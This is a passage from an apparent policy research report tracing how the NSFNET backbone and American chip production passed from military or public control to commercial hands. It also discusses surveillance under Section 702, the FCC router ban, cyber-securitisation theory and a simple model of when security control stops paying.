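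ANS treated one set of lines as two networks, the NSFNET for research traffic and ANSnet for its own customers. Both used the same equipment, so congestion on one slowed the other, but NSF's policy applied only to the NSFNET. In May 1991 ANS created a for-profit subsidiary, ANS CO+RE, to sell the commercial service. ANS's competitors learned of the arrangement after one of them asked NSF for the documents, almost a year after Wolff's letter.

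CIX then asked ANS to join the exchange. ANS refused the standard terms, which would have ended its position as the only seller of commercial access to the NSFNET. ANS did not connect to the exchange until June 1992.

ANS argued that companies would pay for a better network than NSF could afford. Elise Gerich, who managed engineering at Merit, said that NSF's money alone would have bought fewer spare connections. This is plausible, since the upgrade to 45 megabits per second needed equipment that nobody yet sold. But ANS claimed to contribute twice as much to the backbone as NSF did, and Gordon Cook, a journalist who studied its tax documents, disputed this. He estimated that ANS put in at most 4 per cent more than the government and, on a stricter reading, made a profit from the NSFNET. ANS's first customer, the state network of North Carolina, had belonged to a regional network that NSF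 subsidised.

Wolff (1991), in *ANS Competitor to Announce?*, replied to critics that Merit had won its agreement in an open competition. That was true of the 1987 award, but the bidders had competed to run a research backbone, not for the right to sell commercial access to it.

The dispute over which companies could profit from public lines, and on what terms, reached Congress in March 1992. Eric Hood testified to the House Subcommittee on Science on behalf of an association of research networks that included both ANS and PSI (*Management of NSF Network*, 1992). He praised NSF but insisted that it should hire at least two competing companies to connect the regions. Nico Habermann, the NSF official responsible for computing, said the government should stay involved to support research on faster networks, help remote places and under-represented groups take part, and bring schools online.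 He did not cite national defence as a reason.

In March 1993, NSF's Inspector General, who reviews the agency's conduct, reported on the 1990 decision. NSF had kept so few records of it that investigators had to reconstruct the reasons from interviews. They found no sign that anyone had reviewed the decision and concluded that NSF should have announced it. All this, the Inspector General wrote, "reduces our confidence" in what NSF had done. The criticisms concerned procedure and did not reverse the move towards commercial use.

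Rick Boucher, who chaired the subcommittee, had meanwhile introduced a bill to remove the acceptable use policy. Congress passed a more cautious version in October 1992 as part of the Scientific and Advanced-Technology Act, which let NSF's network carry commercial traffic if this would make it more useful for research and education. After that, a company no longer had to show that each use directly served a scholar. The Act gave wider legal permission for commercial activity that had already begun. Commercial mail had been crossing into the federal networks since 1988, and ANS had been selling access since 1991.

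### How NSF removed the backbone

At a Harvard workshop in March 1990, Wolff distinguished commercialising the internet from privatising it, according to Brian Kahin's summary report. Commercialisation meant letting commercial users and providers onto the internet, while privatisation meant ending the government's role in providing or subsidising the service. The 1992 Act dealt with commercialisation, but NSF still had to find a way to stop running a backbone.

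NSF could not simply switch the backbone off. The regional networks exchanged traffic through it, and if each moved to a different company, their users could no longer reach each other unless those companies also connected their networks. Wolff (1992), in *Testimony of Dr. Stephen S. Wolff*, told Boucher's subcommittee that in November 1991 the National Science Board, NSF's governing body, had approved a plan for the next stage. NSF published a draft design in June 1992 and received more than 240 pages of comments, many of them from firms worried that a few companies would win everything.

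The revised tender, the National Science Foundation's *Network Access Point Manager Routing Arbiter Regional Network Providers* (1993), split up the backbone's work. Companies would carry ordinary long-distance traffic on their own competing backbones. These backbones would connect at network access points, exchanges open to commercial, research and government networks. A "routing arbiter" would keep the records showing where each network should send its packets. NSF would also pay for a small, very fast backbone for researchers who needed one.

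Regional networks still received public money, but they now used it to buy service from any company that connected to the access points. The government was therefore subsidizing the buyers of network service instead of the seller. Seventeen regional and midlevel networks received these awards, and NSF planned to phase out the support over four years.

In February 1994 NSF announced the managers of four access points, in or near New York, Washington, Chicago and California. The regional networks were supposed to leave the old backbone by October, but they all missed the deadline and moved over the next six months. Merit shut the backbone down on 30 April 1995. *Merit Retires NSFNET Backbone Service*, the consortium's announcement, quotes Gerich calling it a "grand experiment". NSF stopped sponsoring the access points in August 1996.

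The market that replaced the NSFNET was not very open to newcomers. The access points soon became congested, as Kende describes, and companies made their own arrangements for exchanging traffic. Two networks of similar size might carry each other's traffic without payment, which is called peering, while a smaller network usually had to pay a larger one. Kesan and Shah blame NSF for not requiring large backbones to connect with rivals on equal terms. They also argue that NSF missed a chance to build better security and privacy into the network while redesigning it.

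### Why NSF let go

Commercial pressure clearly affected this second transfer. Regional networks wanted business customers, and companies complained to Congress until NSF designed a system with room for more than one of them. But NSF also had its own reason to stop supporting the backbone. Wolff compared it to the campus computing centres that NSF had supported until universities could buy the same services elsewhere. "If you don't stop doing old things, then you can't start any new things," he said. Once a service became an ordinary commercial product, he saw "no reason for NSF to be supporting it".

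The two motives are hard to separate. NSF could stop paying only when researchers had someone else to buy from, so it needed a commercial market, though a handful of capable suppliers was enough. Wolff also wanted business customers because a busier network would cost universities less. He was making a commercial argument, but he was not claiming that business had become more important than research.

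Deregulation made privatisation the expected outcome. In 1988 the computer scientist Leonard Kleinrock told Congress that any government network would eventually pass to the telecommunications industry. The next year Senator Al Gore introduced a bill that would end the public network "when commercial networks can meet the networking needs of American researchers". The Bush administration and Gore disagreed about who should pay for the network at first, but neither proposed permanent public ownership. Senator Daniel Inouye later proposed reserving part of the country's network capacity for non-commercial use, but his proposal won almost no support.

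On 21 December 1992, Gore said private companies would build and principally fund the "information highways". Kesan and Shah point out that four telephone companies gave the Democratic Party a total of $90,000 the same day. The money might have influenced his view of who should pay for construction, but it cannot explain the plan to privatise, which he had put into a bill three years earlier.

The research community's preference for open protocols made privatisation technically easier, because any company could build a compatible network. Researchers also wanted to connect more people, which made a larger internet attractive. But many academics feared that commercial operation would raise prices or lower the quality of their service. George Strawn, who wrote NSF's draft design, remembered that they wanted to "keep it in the family".

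The end of the Cold War is a weaker explanation. Before the Berlin Wall opened in November 1989, the Pentagon had separated MILNET, NSF had opened its backbone and Kleinrock had told Congress to expect privatisation. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, a month after the National Science Board approved NSF's plan. Kesan and Shah attribute the agreement between the parties to a shared belief in deregulation and competition. The end of the Cold War may have made officials less anxious about the network, but Frazer records no military objection to privatisation that the Soviet collapse could have removed.

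### The release came before the boom

All of these pressures acted on a civilian agency. NSF paid for the backbone, universities and companies ran it, and NSF decided what it could carry. By the signs of security control set out earlier, the NSFNET was already outside defence authority when it opened in 1986. In 1995, companies and their customers took over from a science agency. This is good evidence that a commercial market can help to end public provision by a civilian agency, but little evidence about whether it can weaken a defence ministry's control.

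The commercial boom cannot have caused the armed forces to move to their own network, because it began about ten years after they had done so. The Pentagon finished separating its network in September 1984. In early 1992 the internet had about five million users, according to Hood's testimony, and most of the institutions he described were universities, laboratories and government offices. Kende puts the number of users at 20 million by the end of 1994, when there were still only 2,738 websites and Netscape had just released the first commercial browser.

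The explanation could still hold if officials acted on the value they expected the network to have. That fits NSF, whose advisers and supporters in Congress talked openly about a future market from 1988, but not the Pentagon. Neither of Heiden's reasons for the split concerned a market, and AT&T had turned the network down about a decade earlier.

The explanation that the technology was easy to copy fits the record somewhat better. NSF could build a civilian network with published protocols and rented telephone lines, so the Pentagon did not have to give up the ARPANET. But DARPA also helped by letting NSFNET traffic use the ARPANET, so nobody was trying to keep the technology from spreading.

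Kende argues that the decision to rely on companies both recognised the growth of commercial networks and "helped to propel that growth", because companies now had to invest in their own lines and exchanges. If so, the internet's enormous commercial value today is partly a result of its release, and is therefore poor evidence of why officials released it.

Commercial value helps explain why companies, rather than a public agency, ended up running the civilian internet. It may also have made it harder for the state to restore security control once businesses depended on the network, but the Pentagon had left years earlier for other reasons.

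## Did the internet really stop being a security matter?

The Pentagon moved its own users to a separate network in 1984, and companies took over the public one in 1995. Critics argue that the government stayed involved for security reasons after the owners changed. American intelligence agencies collect messages from the commercial internet, the armed forces prepare to fight on it, and the government decides which foreign equipment may be sold for use on it. If these critics are right, the internet is a poor example of a military technology that became civilian, and there is little change for commercial value to explain.

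### Levine's argument

The journalist Yasha Levine, who traces the ARPANET to counterinsurgency research, goes furthest in arguing that the internet is still a security matter. In *Surveillance Valley* (2018), he concludes: "The Internet was developed as a weapon and remains a weapon today."

In an interview with Jutel, *In surveillance valley* (2018), Levine said he thought the Pentagon wanted computer networks to act as "sensors in society". Officials could feed signs of unrest into models, then decide whether to offer concessions or break up a movement. During the Vietnam War, ARPA scattered wireless sensors in the jungle, and a computer turned their signals into maps that planners used to choose bombing targets. Levine doubts that such systems work as well as their promoters or critics believe. The Viet Cong learned to drive empty trucks past the sensors, and American aircraft bombed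 empty jungle.

In *The Long View*, a review of Levine's book, Gade (2018) finds the historical evidence thin. Levine emphasises that William Godel, an intelligence officer who ran ARPA's counterinsurgency work, transferred surplus money to the agency's computing office. But, as Gade points out, ARPA took the ARPANET's first million dollars from missile research, and that did not make the network a missile project. Levine also relies on a 1970s NBC News report that the Pentagon had sent files on American protesters across a new computer network. Gade infers from a defence official's 1975 testimony to Congress that the reporter had probably confused several systems. The official had an obvious interest in giving that impression, but even an accurate report would not show why ARPA built the network.

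The Cambridge Project, which developed software for social scientists at Harvard and MIT, is harder to judge. Levine lists data banks it was supposed to build, including one on youth movements. John Klensin, who sat on its steering committee, told Gade that nobody tried to build a central archive and that the project did no classified research. Klensin's account is one participant's memory, but according to Gade, Levine never says what anyone used the software for.

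Levine is more persuasive about the present. As he says in WNYC Studios' *Surveillance Valley*, "the NSA does not run its own social media platform". Facebook runs one and gathers data for its own business, and the NSA can obtain that data through a court or by breaking in. Gade agrees that today's internet is a surveillance platform, but blames the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the money it brought to private intelligence contractors.

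Levine's account of Tor, a network that hides its users' identities, suggests that a security agency may also want civilians on its technology for reasons unrelated to profit. Tor began in a US naval laboratory as a way to protect spies. If only American agents had used it, any website could have recognised a Tor visitor as an American agent, so the system needed as many ordinary users as possible. Levine has seen no evidence that the government has a secret way in.

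### What the 2013 disclosures revealed

In June 2013 the press began publishing classified documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014) describes two programmes they revealed. In one, the NSA collected records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk, but not their contents. Congress ended this in 2015. The other, under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, collects the contents of emails and calls.

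Section 702 grew out of a secret programme, begun soon after the September 2001 attacks, in which the government intercepted international messages without going to the usual court. The press exposed the programme in 2005, and Congress created a legal basis for such collection in 2008. Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence approve categories of information to collect, and a special court reviews them along with the rules for handling the results. The court does not approve individual targets, who must be foreigners believed to be outside the United States.

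The government then orders companies to help. In PRISM collection, it gives an internet company a "selector", such as an email address, and the company must supply the messages sent to or from that selector. In "upstream" collection, the NSA obtains messages in transit from the companies that run the internet's long-distance lines. When the board reported in 2014, upstream collection could also take in a message between two other people if it contained a target's address. If several messages travelled together, the NSA might acquire all of them because one matched.

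The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF 2014), a digital rights group, cited a court opinion for the figure of 13.25 million internet "transactions" gathered through upstream collection in the first half of 2011. PRISM had 117,675 targets in April 2013. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for limits on surveillance, says the government scans nearly all international communications that enter or leave the United States over the internet backbone. The oversight board found the programme valuable and saw no intentional abuse, but thought parts of it came close to being unconstitutional. The board's confidence now looks partly misplaced. According to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026), FBI analysts improperly searched the collected material for information about Americans, including people connected with the racial justice protests of 2020 and the Capitol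 riot of 2021.

PRISM works because people all over the world use American email and messaging services. The agencies did not need to own those services, and they had more to collect as the companies succeeded abroad.

### Armed forces and router bans

The Pentagon has also prepared to attack and defend computer networks. During the Kosovo war in 1999, it considered hacking Serbian banks but held back, largely because it was unsure whether such attacks would be war crimes. Ten years later it created US Cyber Command, whose first commander was also director of the NSA. In 2018 Cyber Command became a full combatant command, with the same standing as those responsible for Europe or the Pacific. Although private companies own much of cyberspace, the United States now treats it as a domain of war alongside land, sea, air and space, and NATO has also treated it as a domain of war since 2016.

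The government's control over equipment is easier to see. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), a civilian regulator, keeps a "Covered List" of communications equipment considered an unacceptable security risk. The FCC must carry out national security agencies' decisions about what belongs on the list, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026). Listed equipment cannot get the FCC authorisation that most electronic devices need before anyone can import or sell them in the United States.

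The FCC's Covered List used to name particular suppliers, such as the Chinese company Huawei. It has since expanded to entire categories of foreign-produced technology, including consumer routers, the boxes that connect a home to the internet (Badgi, 2026, *The FCC Covered List*). The rule applies to every foreign country, although Morrison Foerster's lawyers say it is widely understood to target China.

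The market has made the ban hard to apply. Hively's 2026 article is titled *There isn't a single consumer Wi-Fi router that is 100% American-made*. The FCC let models it had already authorised stay legal and offered producers exemptions. Asus, a Taiwanese manufacturer, got one for its whole range of consumer routers (Telecompaper, *Asus wins Covered List exemption for consumer router line-up*). The FCC also gave members of two carriers' associations a year in which they may modify exempted foreign routers (Telecompaper, *FCC issues Covered List waiver for ISP-modified internet routers*). These exceptions give the commercial explanation some support, since they covered products that the country could not easily do without. But officials kept the ban, and companies had to ask for permission to sell goods that had previously needed only routine approval.

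### How computer security became national security

The Copenhagen School, which developed securitisation theory, did not at first think computer networks needed separate study. In their 1998 book, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde divide security into sectors, such as military, economic and environmental, because people describe threats differently in each. The Pentagon had warned of catastrophic hacking, but the three thought these warnings had no effect on other security issues.

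Hansen and Nissenbaum, in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (2009), argue that events had made this judgement out of date. President Clinton set up a commission on protecting critical infrastructure in 1996, and President Bush issued a national strategy for securing cyberspace in 2003. Hansen and Nissenbaum define cyber security as computer security plus securitisation. An engineer who repairs a faulty program is doing computer security. The fault becomes a matter of national security when someone persuades an audience that it endangers the state, the economy or society. A committee of American computer scientists was already making this kind of argument in 1991, when it warned that a future terrorist might do "more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb".

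Hansen and Nissenbaum identify three patterns in how people make this case. In one, "hypersecuritisation", speakers describe a chain of disasters that spreads almost instantly from the network to everything connected to it. The scenario for a 1996 RAND exercise included looted banks, crashing trains and planes, failing cash machines and a manipulated stock market. Speakers who warned about nuclear war could point to Hiroshima, but nobody had seen a digital catastrophe on this scale, so officials compared it to older events, as in "electronic Pearl Harbor". Without a precedent, such warnings are easy to dismiss as exaggeration but hard to disprove.

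"Everyday security practices" connect these scenarios with ordinary experience. Someone who has lost money to credit card fraud may find an attack on the banking system more plausible. Governments and companies also ask individuals to help, because an attacker can take over a carelessly protected home computer and use it against others. The owner is therefore both a partner in national security and a possible threat to it. FBI officials suggested licensing computer owners like drivers.

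The remaining pattern, "technification", is to present the subject as one that only experts can understand and to treat their solutions as politically neutral. Computer scientists know things that voters and ministers don't, but decisions about whom to monitor, or which risks to accept, are still political. Hansen and Nissenbaum therefore distinguish technification from desecuritisation, which opens a subject to public argument. A government could transfer network security from generals to engineers without giving the public any more say.

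Their analysis also explains how a network can be privately owned and still be a security issue. The 2003 strategy treated the network as vital to national security but left most of it in private hands. It called the private sector "best equipped and structured to respond" to cyber threats, and promised that the federal government would not intrude into homes, small businesses or universities to secure their computers.

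Clinton's commission began a year after the National Science Foundation closed its backbone, so the government began to treat a failure of the network as a national danger almost as soon as the network had been commercialised. Hansen and Nissenbaum do not attribute this to commercial growth alone, but their account implies that dependence mattered. Officials worried about the internet because banks, power companies and transport were coming to rely on networked computers. A technology's growing civilian value can therefore attract the attention of security agencies, whether or not it weakens their control.

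### Estonia in 2007

Hansen and Nissenbaum test their ideas on what newspapers called the first war in cyberspace. In April 2007, Estonian authorities decided to move a memorial to Soviet soldiers from the centre of Tallinn to a military graveyard. Many in the Russian minority saw this as an attack on their place in the country. In the unrest that followed, one person died, about 100 were injured and police arrested 1,300.

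Attackers brought down the websites of Estonia's president, parliament, government agencies, news media and two largest banks by flooding them with traffic. Someone also posted a false apology in the prime minister's name. The defence minister called the attacks "a national security situation".

Estonia failed to persuade its allies that this was an armed attack requiring collective defence under NATO's treaty. Investigators could not prove that the Russian state was responsible, because much of the traffic came from hijacked computers in about 50 countries. The attackers had also left power and transport systems alone, and the *Daily Mail* noted that "no one died".

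The Estonian government still got much of what it wanted. NATO adopted a cyber defence policy and supported a new research centre in Tallinn. It had previously concentrated on its own encrypted communications, but now began to help protect its members' open networks. Twenty-four years after MILNET let the Pentagon stop looking after a civilian network, a military alliance was concerned with whether the public could reach a bank's website.

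Some security scholars think this was the wrong direction and that cyber security should be a task for society as a whole. They argue that the Estonian attacks grew out of an ethnic dispute and that civilians suffered most of the disruption. They also say that intelligence agencies keep too much secret. The NSA, for example, kept quiet about a flaw in Windows to use it for spying. Somebody leaked the agency's tool for exploiting it, and in 2017 others used the tool to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. WannaCry reached 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals before an independent researcher found a way to stop it.

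These scholars would give police, civilian ministries, companies and local services the leading role. The armed forces would defend their own systems and help with coordination, and officials would talk about recovering from attacks rather than about digital apocalypse. WannaCry is good evidence against hoarding software flaws, but it doesn't fully support the rest of the proposal. Microsoft had released a patch for current versions of Windows two months before the attack, and many organisations had not installed it. Companies have often been reluctant to accept the cost of security or legal liability for failures, so a government that withdrew its security agencies would still have to make others do the work.

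### What stayed civilian

A government can spy on a network, attack it and worry about it without deciding who runs it or who may join. Similarly, armies use roads and bomb bridges without making a country's roads military property. Privacy International's *Blurring the Line* sharply criticizes the growing links between technology companies and the military, but it still describes the last thirty years of technology as based on "open research and systems, global access and trade".

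Ownership also affects how agencies can spy. Because companies hold the messages, the government needs legal authority to make them cooperate, and Congress can refuse to renew that authority. It refused in June 2026, and Section 702 expired. This was a limited defeat for the agencies. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that existing court orders allow collection to continue until 17 March 2027, and leading Democrats on the intelligence committees want to restore the law. Senator Ron Wyden and other opponents want major reforms first, including a long-sought warrant requirement. Levine would answer that agencies can also hack a company without asking anyone. That is true, but a military operator would not need to hack a network it already ran.

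The table shows how the five signs of security control have changed for the public network in the United States. China, which blocks parts of the internet in the name of security, would have very different entries for today.

| Sign | 1975 | 1995 | Today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | **Security control:** the defence budget | **Civilian:** customers, investors, universities and some civilian grants | **Civilian:** mainly customers, advertisers and investors |
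| Who owns and runs it | **Security control:** the Pentagon | **Civilian:** companies and universities | **Civilian:** mainly companies, which must obey surveillance orders |
| Who may use it | **Security control:** people at sites the Pentagon approves | **Civilian:** anyone who can connect or pay | **Civilian:** anyone who can connect or pay |
| What may be published | **Mostly civilian:** open protocols, but secret work on network security | **Mostly civilian:** open protocols and research | **Mostly civilian:** open protocols and research, though agencies keep some software flaws secret |
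| What may be exported | **Mixed:** published designs circulate, but advanced computers and encryption need licences | **Mixed:** ordinary services trade freely, but strong encryption and the fastest computers need licences | **Mixed:** ordinary services trade freely, but some advanced equipment needs a licence |

The ARPANET was under defence authority in 1975, but officials were largely against using it for military applications, according to Miles Fidelman in the mailing-list discussion *Yasha Levine's Surveillance Valley*. Fidelman worked on the Defense Data Network when it split from the ARPANET. People at military research sites kept using the ARPANET's email "because it just worked".

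Funding, ownership and access passed from security to civilian control between 1975 and 1995 and have stayed there. Publication was mostly open throughout. Trade is the least settled of the five, and the table understates the recent tightening because its trade sign covers only exports. The router ban restricts imports, and under it officials advised by security agencies now make a decision that shoppers used to make. The signs track who has authority over a technology, not who watches its users, so most rows could still have civilian entries even if the NSA read every message on the internet.

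Levine's objection therefore refutes the claim that the internet stopped being a security matter. Of Hansen's forms of desecuritisation, "replacement" is closest to what happened. The Pentagon gave up managing a research network, and within a few years officials were treating the commercial one as something to defend, exploit and attack. It is still true, more narrowly, that civilians came to pay for the public internet, run it and use it without a security agency's approval. Commercial value could help explain that change only if security agencies could accept a network they did not run, and surveillance made that easier.

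## How could growing commercial value loosen security control?

Chips are a better case than the internet for studying how commercial growth weakens security control, because the Pentagon left the public internet before much of a market for it existed. A chip, or integrated circuit, combines many transistors and their connections on one piece of silicon. The American government bought nearly all the early ones, and economists have sales figures from the first year, divided between the government and other buyers.

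Several things probably have to happen before commercial value loosens control. Large civilian sales make the product cheaper, and civilian firms start to release new versions faster than the armed forces can buy them. The firms grow strong enough to resist rules they dislike. Eventually the armed forces depend on civilian suppliers, so a rule that hurts those suppliers also hurts the military. The history of chips supports some of these steps much better than others.

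### The government's share of the chip market

In 1958, Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated the first working circuit made entirely of semiconductor material. He had no government funding, though he knew the armed forces wanted smaller electronics. According to *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a RAND study of the industry, the Army, Navy and Air Force were each paying for their own ways of shrinking circuits, and his invention fitted none of their programmes.

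Private buyers were sceptical of integrated circuits at first. IBM, then the largest private customer of every major semiconductor company, decided against using them in its new 360 series of computers. Two government decisions moved them into large-scale production. In 1962 NASA announced that the prototype guidance computer for its Apollo spacecraft would use integrated circuits, and the Air Force soon chose them for the Minuteman II missile.

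The economist John Tilton compiled the early sales figures, which Slomovic reproduces. The column for other buyers is the total minus the government's purchases.

| Year | Total sales, $ million | Government, $ million | Other buyers, $ million | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
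| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

Tilton had to estimate the government's purchases for 1962 to 1964. He counts purchases by NASA, the CIA and two civilian agencies as well as the Pentagon, so the Pentagon's own share was smaller than the government's. The government bought more chips every year, and its share fell only because other buyers increased their purchases much faster.

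For semiconductors of all kinds, including single transistors, the government's share fell from 48 per cent in 1960 to 25 per cent in 1968 and 6 per cent in 1973, then recovered to 12 per cent in 1977. Estimates based on what buyers used the devices for show a slower decline, with military and aerospace uses at about a quarter of sales in 1972, when the government's recorded share was 12 per cent. These estimates include some private aerospace customers, but the two series are close by the end of the decade. Slomovic gives a military share of 10 per cent for 1979 and about 7 per cent for the mid-1980s. More recently, the trade magazine Microwave Journal reported estimates that military systems use less than 1 per cent of all microelectronic components. That figure exaggerates the later decline because it counts parts rather than dollars, and military parts tend to be expensive.

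### How military orders helped to create the civilian market

Chips get cheaper as manufacturers learn to produce fewer faulty ones, cut more from each silicon wafer, and automate assembly or move it to countries with lower wages. For one kind of memory chip in the 1970s, the price of storing one bit fell to 68 per cent of its previous level each time production doubled. At that rate, ten doublings, or about a thousand times the output, would cut the price to roughly 2 per cent of its starting level.

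Price competition began while the government was still the main customer. In May 1964 Electronics (1964), another trade magazine, asked whether a price war in integrated circuits had broken out. The government bought 85 per cent of the chips sold that year.

In the mid-to-late 1950s, the armed forces paid about twice as much for each semiconductor device as private buyers did. Foray (2025), in *New Interactions between Military and Civilian R&D*, explains that military orders opened civilian markets because suppliers learned from filling them how to make better products at lower cost. Suppliers could then sell to civilian customers who would never have paid the original price.

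So military spending helped to create the technology's commercial value, as it seems to do more generally. ITIF (2019), an American technology policy think tank, summarised a study by Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen of increases in defence research across rich countries after 2001. They found that a 10 per cent rise in public spending on defence research led to a 4.3 per cent rise in private research spending.

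### Why spin-off gets harder

Cowan and Foray argue in *Quandaries in the Economics of Dual Technologies* (1995) that spin-offs are largest early in a technology's life. The history of chips suggests why. In the 1950s nobody knew how best to make electronics smaller, and the armed forces could afford to fund several approaches, most of which failed. Military and civilian users also needed the same basic improvements, such as reliable circuits for missiles and computers. The government often required that a second company make each new device, which spread manufacturing knowledge through the industry.

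Once the basic technology worked, military and commercial customers began to want different things. Military chips had to survive wider ranges of temperature and radiation and pass a special reliability programme. Manufacturers also had to keep supplying the same chip for as long as the weapon remained in service, even though military orders were harder to predict than commercial ones. According to Slomovic, commercial firms lost interest in the military market because of these demands and because the market was small.

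*Beyond Spinoff* (Alic, Branscomb, Carter and colleagues, 1992) questioned whether spin-off had ever been easy. Schmid (*The Diffusion of Military Technology*, 2017) summarises its argument that military and commercial innovation form "two coupled but largely distinct systems". Commercial firms replace a product within a few years and keep adjusting it to what customers want. Military products last for decades, and contractors design them to written requirements and make them in small numbers. Secrecy and export rules keep knowledge inside the military system, special accounting rules discourage other companies from joining it, and high performance requirements push prices beyond what civilians will pay.

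On this view, companies can rarely sell military products unchanged to civilian customers. That was largely true even of chips, the standard example of military technology succeeding commercially. Some military devices went directly into civilian products, but suppliers more often used what they had learned from military production to design different chips for commercial customers.

Schmid used patents held by organisations that serve the armed forces to test the broader claim that military technology spreads poorly. After allowing for other influences, he found no significant difference between the rates at which military and civilian technologies spread into later inventions. This is good evidence against the idea that everything developed for defence stays in defence. But patents are public, so his comparison leaves out whatever agencies kept secret. Military and civilian products may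 also diverge even when the published knowledge behind them spreads freely.

It is also unclear how far the American experience applies elsewhere. Mowery (2010), in *Military R&D and Innovation*, found very little research comparing the United States with its allies. Foray says that France kept its military research so closed that civilian industry gained little from it, whereas the Pentagon placed much of its long-term research in universities and small companies. A government that begins with tighter control may therefore never face much commercial pressure to loosen it, because the civilian market does not develop.

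### Chipmakers who could refuse the money

By the late 1970s the Pentagon was struggling to get up-to-date chips. In 1979 it started the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit (VHSIC) programme to develop better ones for weapons. Its cost grew from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion by 1988.

The programme does not fit the commercial explanation well. The military share of the market had fallen to about 10 per cent, yet the Pentagon imposed new restrictions on the technology it was paying for because it feared that commercial sales would help the Soviet Union copy the chips. Officials could classify the results, exports needed licences, and contracts limited what the companies could publish. The rules covered manufacturing methods as well as the chips.

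Companies responded by avoiding the rules. Intel refused to take part from the beginning, and both Intel and Advanced Micro Devices gave possible security restrictions as a reason. General Electric and Raytheon, which did not get past the first round, paid for similar programmes of their own. IBM stayed in but combined the programme's technology with its own, which the Pentagon could not make it share. The contractors had invested about $300 million of their own money and wanted to sell to the larger civilian market, so they drafted rules for commercial use and sent them to the Pentagon for review. Slomovic predicted that the Pentagon could not stop the technology from spreading "for any length of time".

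In this episode, the size of the civilian market loosened security control by giving companies another source of money, not by persuading officials to relax. Companies that didn't take the Pentagon's money weren't bound by the contract terms attached to it.

Bell Laboratories had used a similar freedom in 1948, before anyone was selling transistors. It had invented the transistor without government funding and worried that the military would classify it, so it told the armed forces only a week before it told the public. Its parent company ran most of America's telephones and was a large enough customer to justify the research on its own. Independent funding protected Bell, and a large market for the technology is only one source of such funding.

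The VHSIC programme also shows how slowly the armed forces adopted new chips. By 1988 only one system, the F-111D aircraft, was receiving new circuit cards that used them. Contractors blamed the managers of weapons programmes, who did not want to risk an untried and still expensive technology. Intel, meanwhile, was a few months from introducing a commercial chip with more than a million transistors.

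Evidence that chipmakers used political power to weaken security control is thinner. Early on, they were happy to sell to the government but did not want it to interfere. When Japanese competitors began to take their customers, they asked Washington for help and obtained a 1986 agreement that restricted Japanese sales of memory chips. The government also agreed to put $100 million a year into Sematech, a research consortium. American computer makers then had trouble buying enough memory chips. Powerful firms may ask the state to leave them alone or to protect them, and the policies one company obtains can harm another.

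### The 1994 Perry memo

On 29 June 1994 Defense Secretary William Perry changed the rules that had helped to separate military from commercial production. His memorandum, *Specifications & Standards* (Department of Defense, 1994), dealt with military specifications, the detailed requirements for how suppliers designed, made and tested what the Pentagon bought.

Under the new policy, buyers had to state what a product should do and leave the design to the supplier. If that was impractical, they had to use a civilian standard. They could use a military specification only as "a last resort", and only with a waiver. Buyers could still reorder existing items without a waiver, and the director of naval nuclear propulsion kept the authority to choose the specifications for ships' reactors. By making commercial standards the normal choice, the memo made it much easier to buy commercial parts.

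Perry's reasons roughly fit the commercial explanation. The memo opens by saying that the department needs access to the best commercial technology. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Perry Begins Overhaul of Defense Procurement*, he complained that military specifications had isolated the defence industry from the rest of American business and left weapons with older technology than new products on the market. *A Survey of Dual-Use Issues* (White, Bell and colleagues, 1996) quotes him as saying that electronics, semiconductors and software had commercial equivalents, so the Pentagon did not need "a defense-unique capability" in them.

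The timing fits less well, because other customers had been buying most of the chips since 1967, twenty-seven years before the memo. The Pentagon had also been trying to rely less on military specifications for over 20 years, with only modest success, according to *Acquisition Reform* (1994), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. The end of the Cold War probably helped Perry succeed where others had not, because smaller budgets made military specifications harder to afford. White and colleagues describe a choice between two options: equipping the armed forces from a shrinking defence industry, with worse results, or adapting military requirements to what commercial industry could supply.

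A bigger problem with using the memo as evidence is that Perry released only the Pentagon's own buyers from the Pentagon's own rules. He did not change who could own a chip factory, publish a design or sell abroad, and export limits on finished computers were a separate matter. Private companies had owned the chip industry from the beginning. Of the five signs of security control, the one that changed most was who paid, and that happened by the late 1960s. The history of chips is therefore strong evidence that a military can come to depend on civilian suppliers, but much weaker evidence that this dependence makes it give up control over anyone else.

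The dependence has since spread well beyond chips. The Congressional Research Service's *The Global Research and Development Landscape* reports that the federal government's share of American research spending fell from 65 to 21 per cent, while business's share rose from 33 to 71 per cent. By 2019 American defence research accounted for only 3.1 per cent of research spending worldwide.

### A model of when control stops paying

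A simple model can make the commercial explanation more exact. It is illustrative and was devised for this report, not taken from the literature.

Let *M* be the value to the armed forces, each year, of having a technology that rivals lack. Control may fail, so let *q* be the chance that it really does keep the technology from them. Let *B* be the civilian value that control destroys each year, such as lost sales and products that nobody gets to use. Control is worth its cost while

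*qM* > *B*

Now suppose that *B* grows at a steady rate *g* and *M* at a steady rate *m*. After *t* years the military benefit is *qMe^(mt)* and the civilian cost is *Be^(gt)*. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives the time at which control stops paying:

*t* = ln(*qM*/*B*) / (*g* − *m*)

In the table, military value starts at ten times civilian value (*M* = 10, *B* = 1), and civilian value grows by about 35 per cent a year with compounding (*g* = 0.3).

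| Chance that control works (*q*) | Growth of military value (*m*) | Years until control stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | About 7 |
| 0.4 | 0 | About 4.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | About 21 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 or more | Never |

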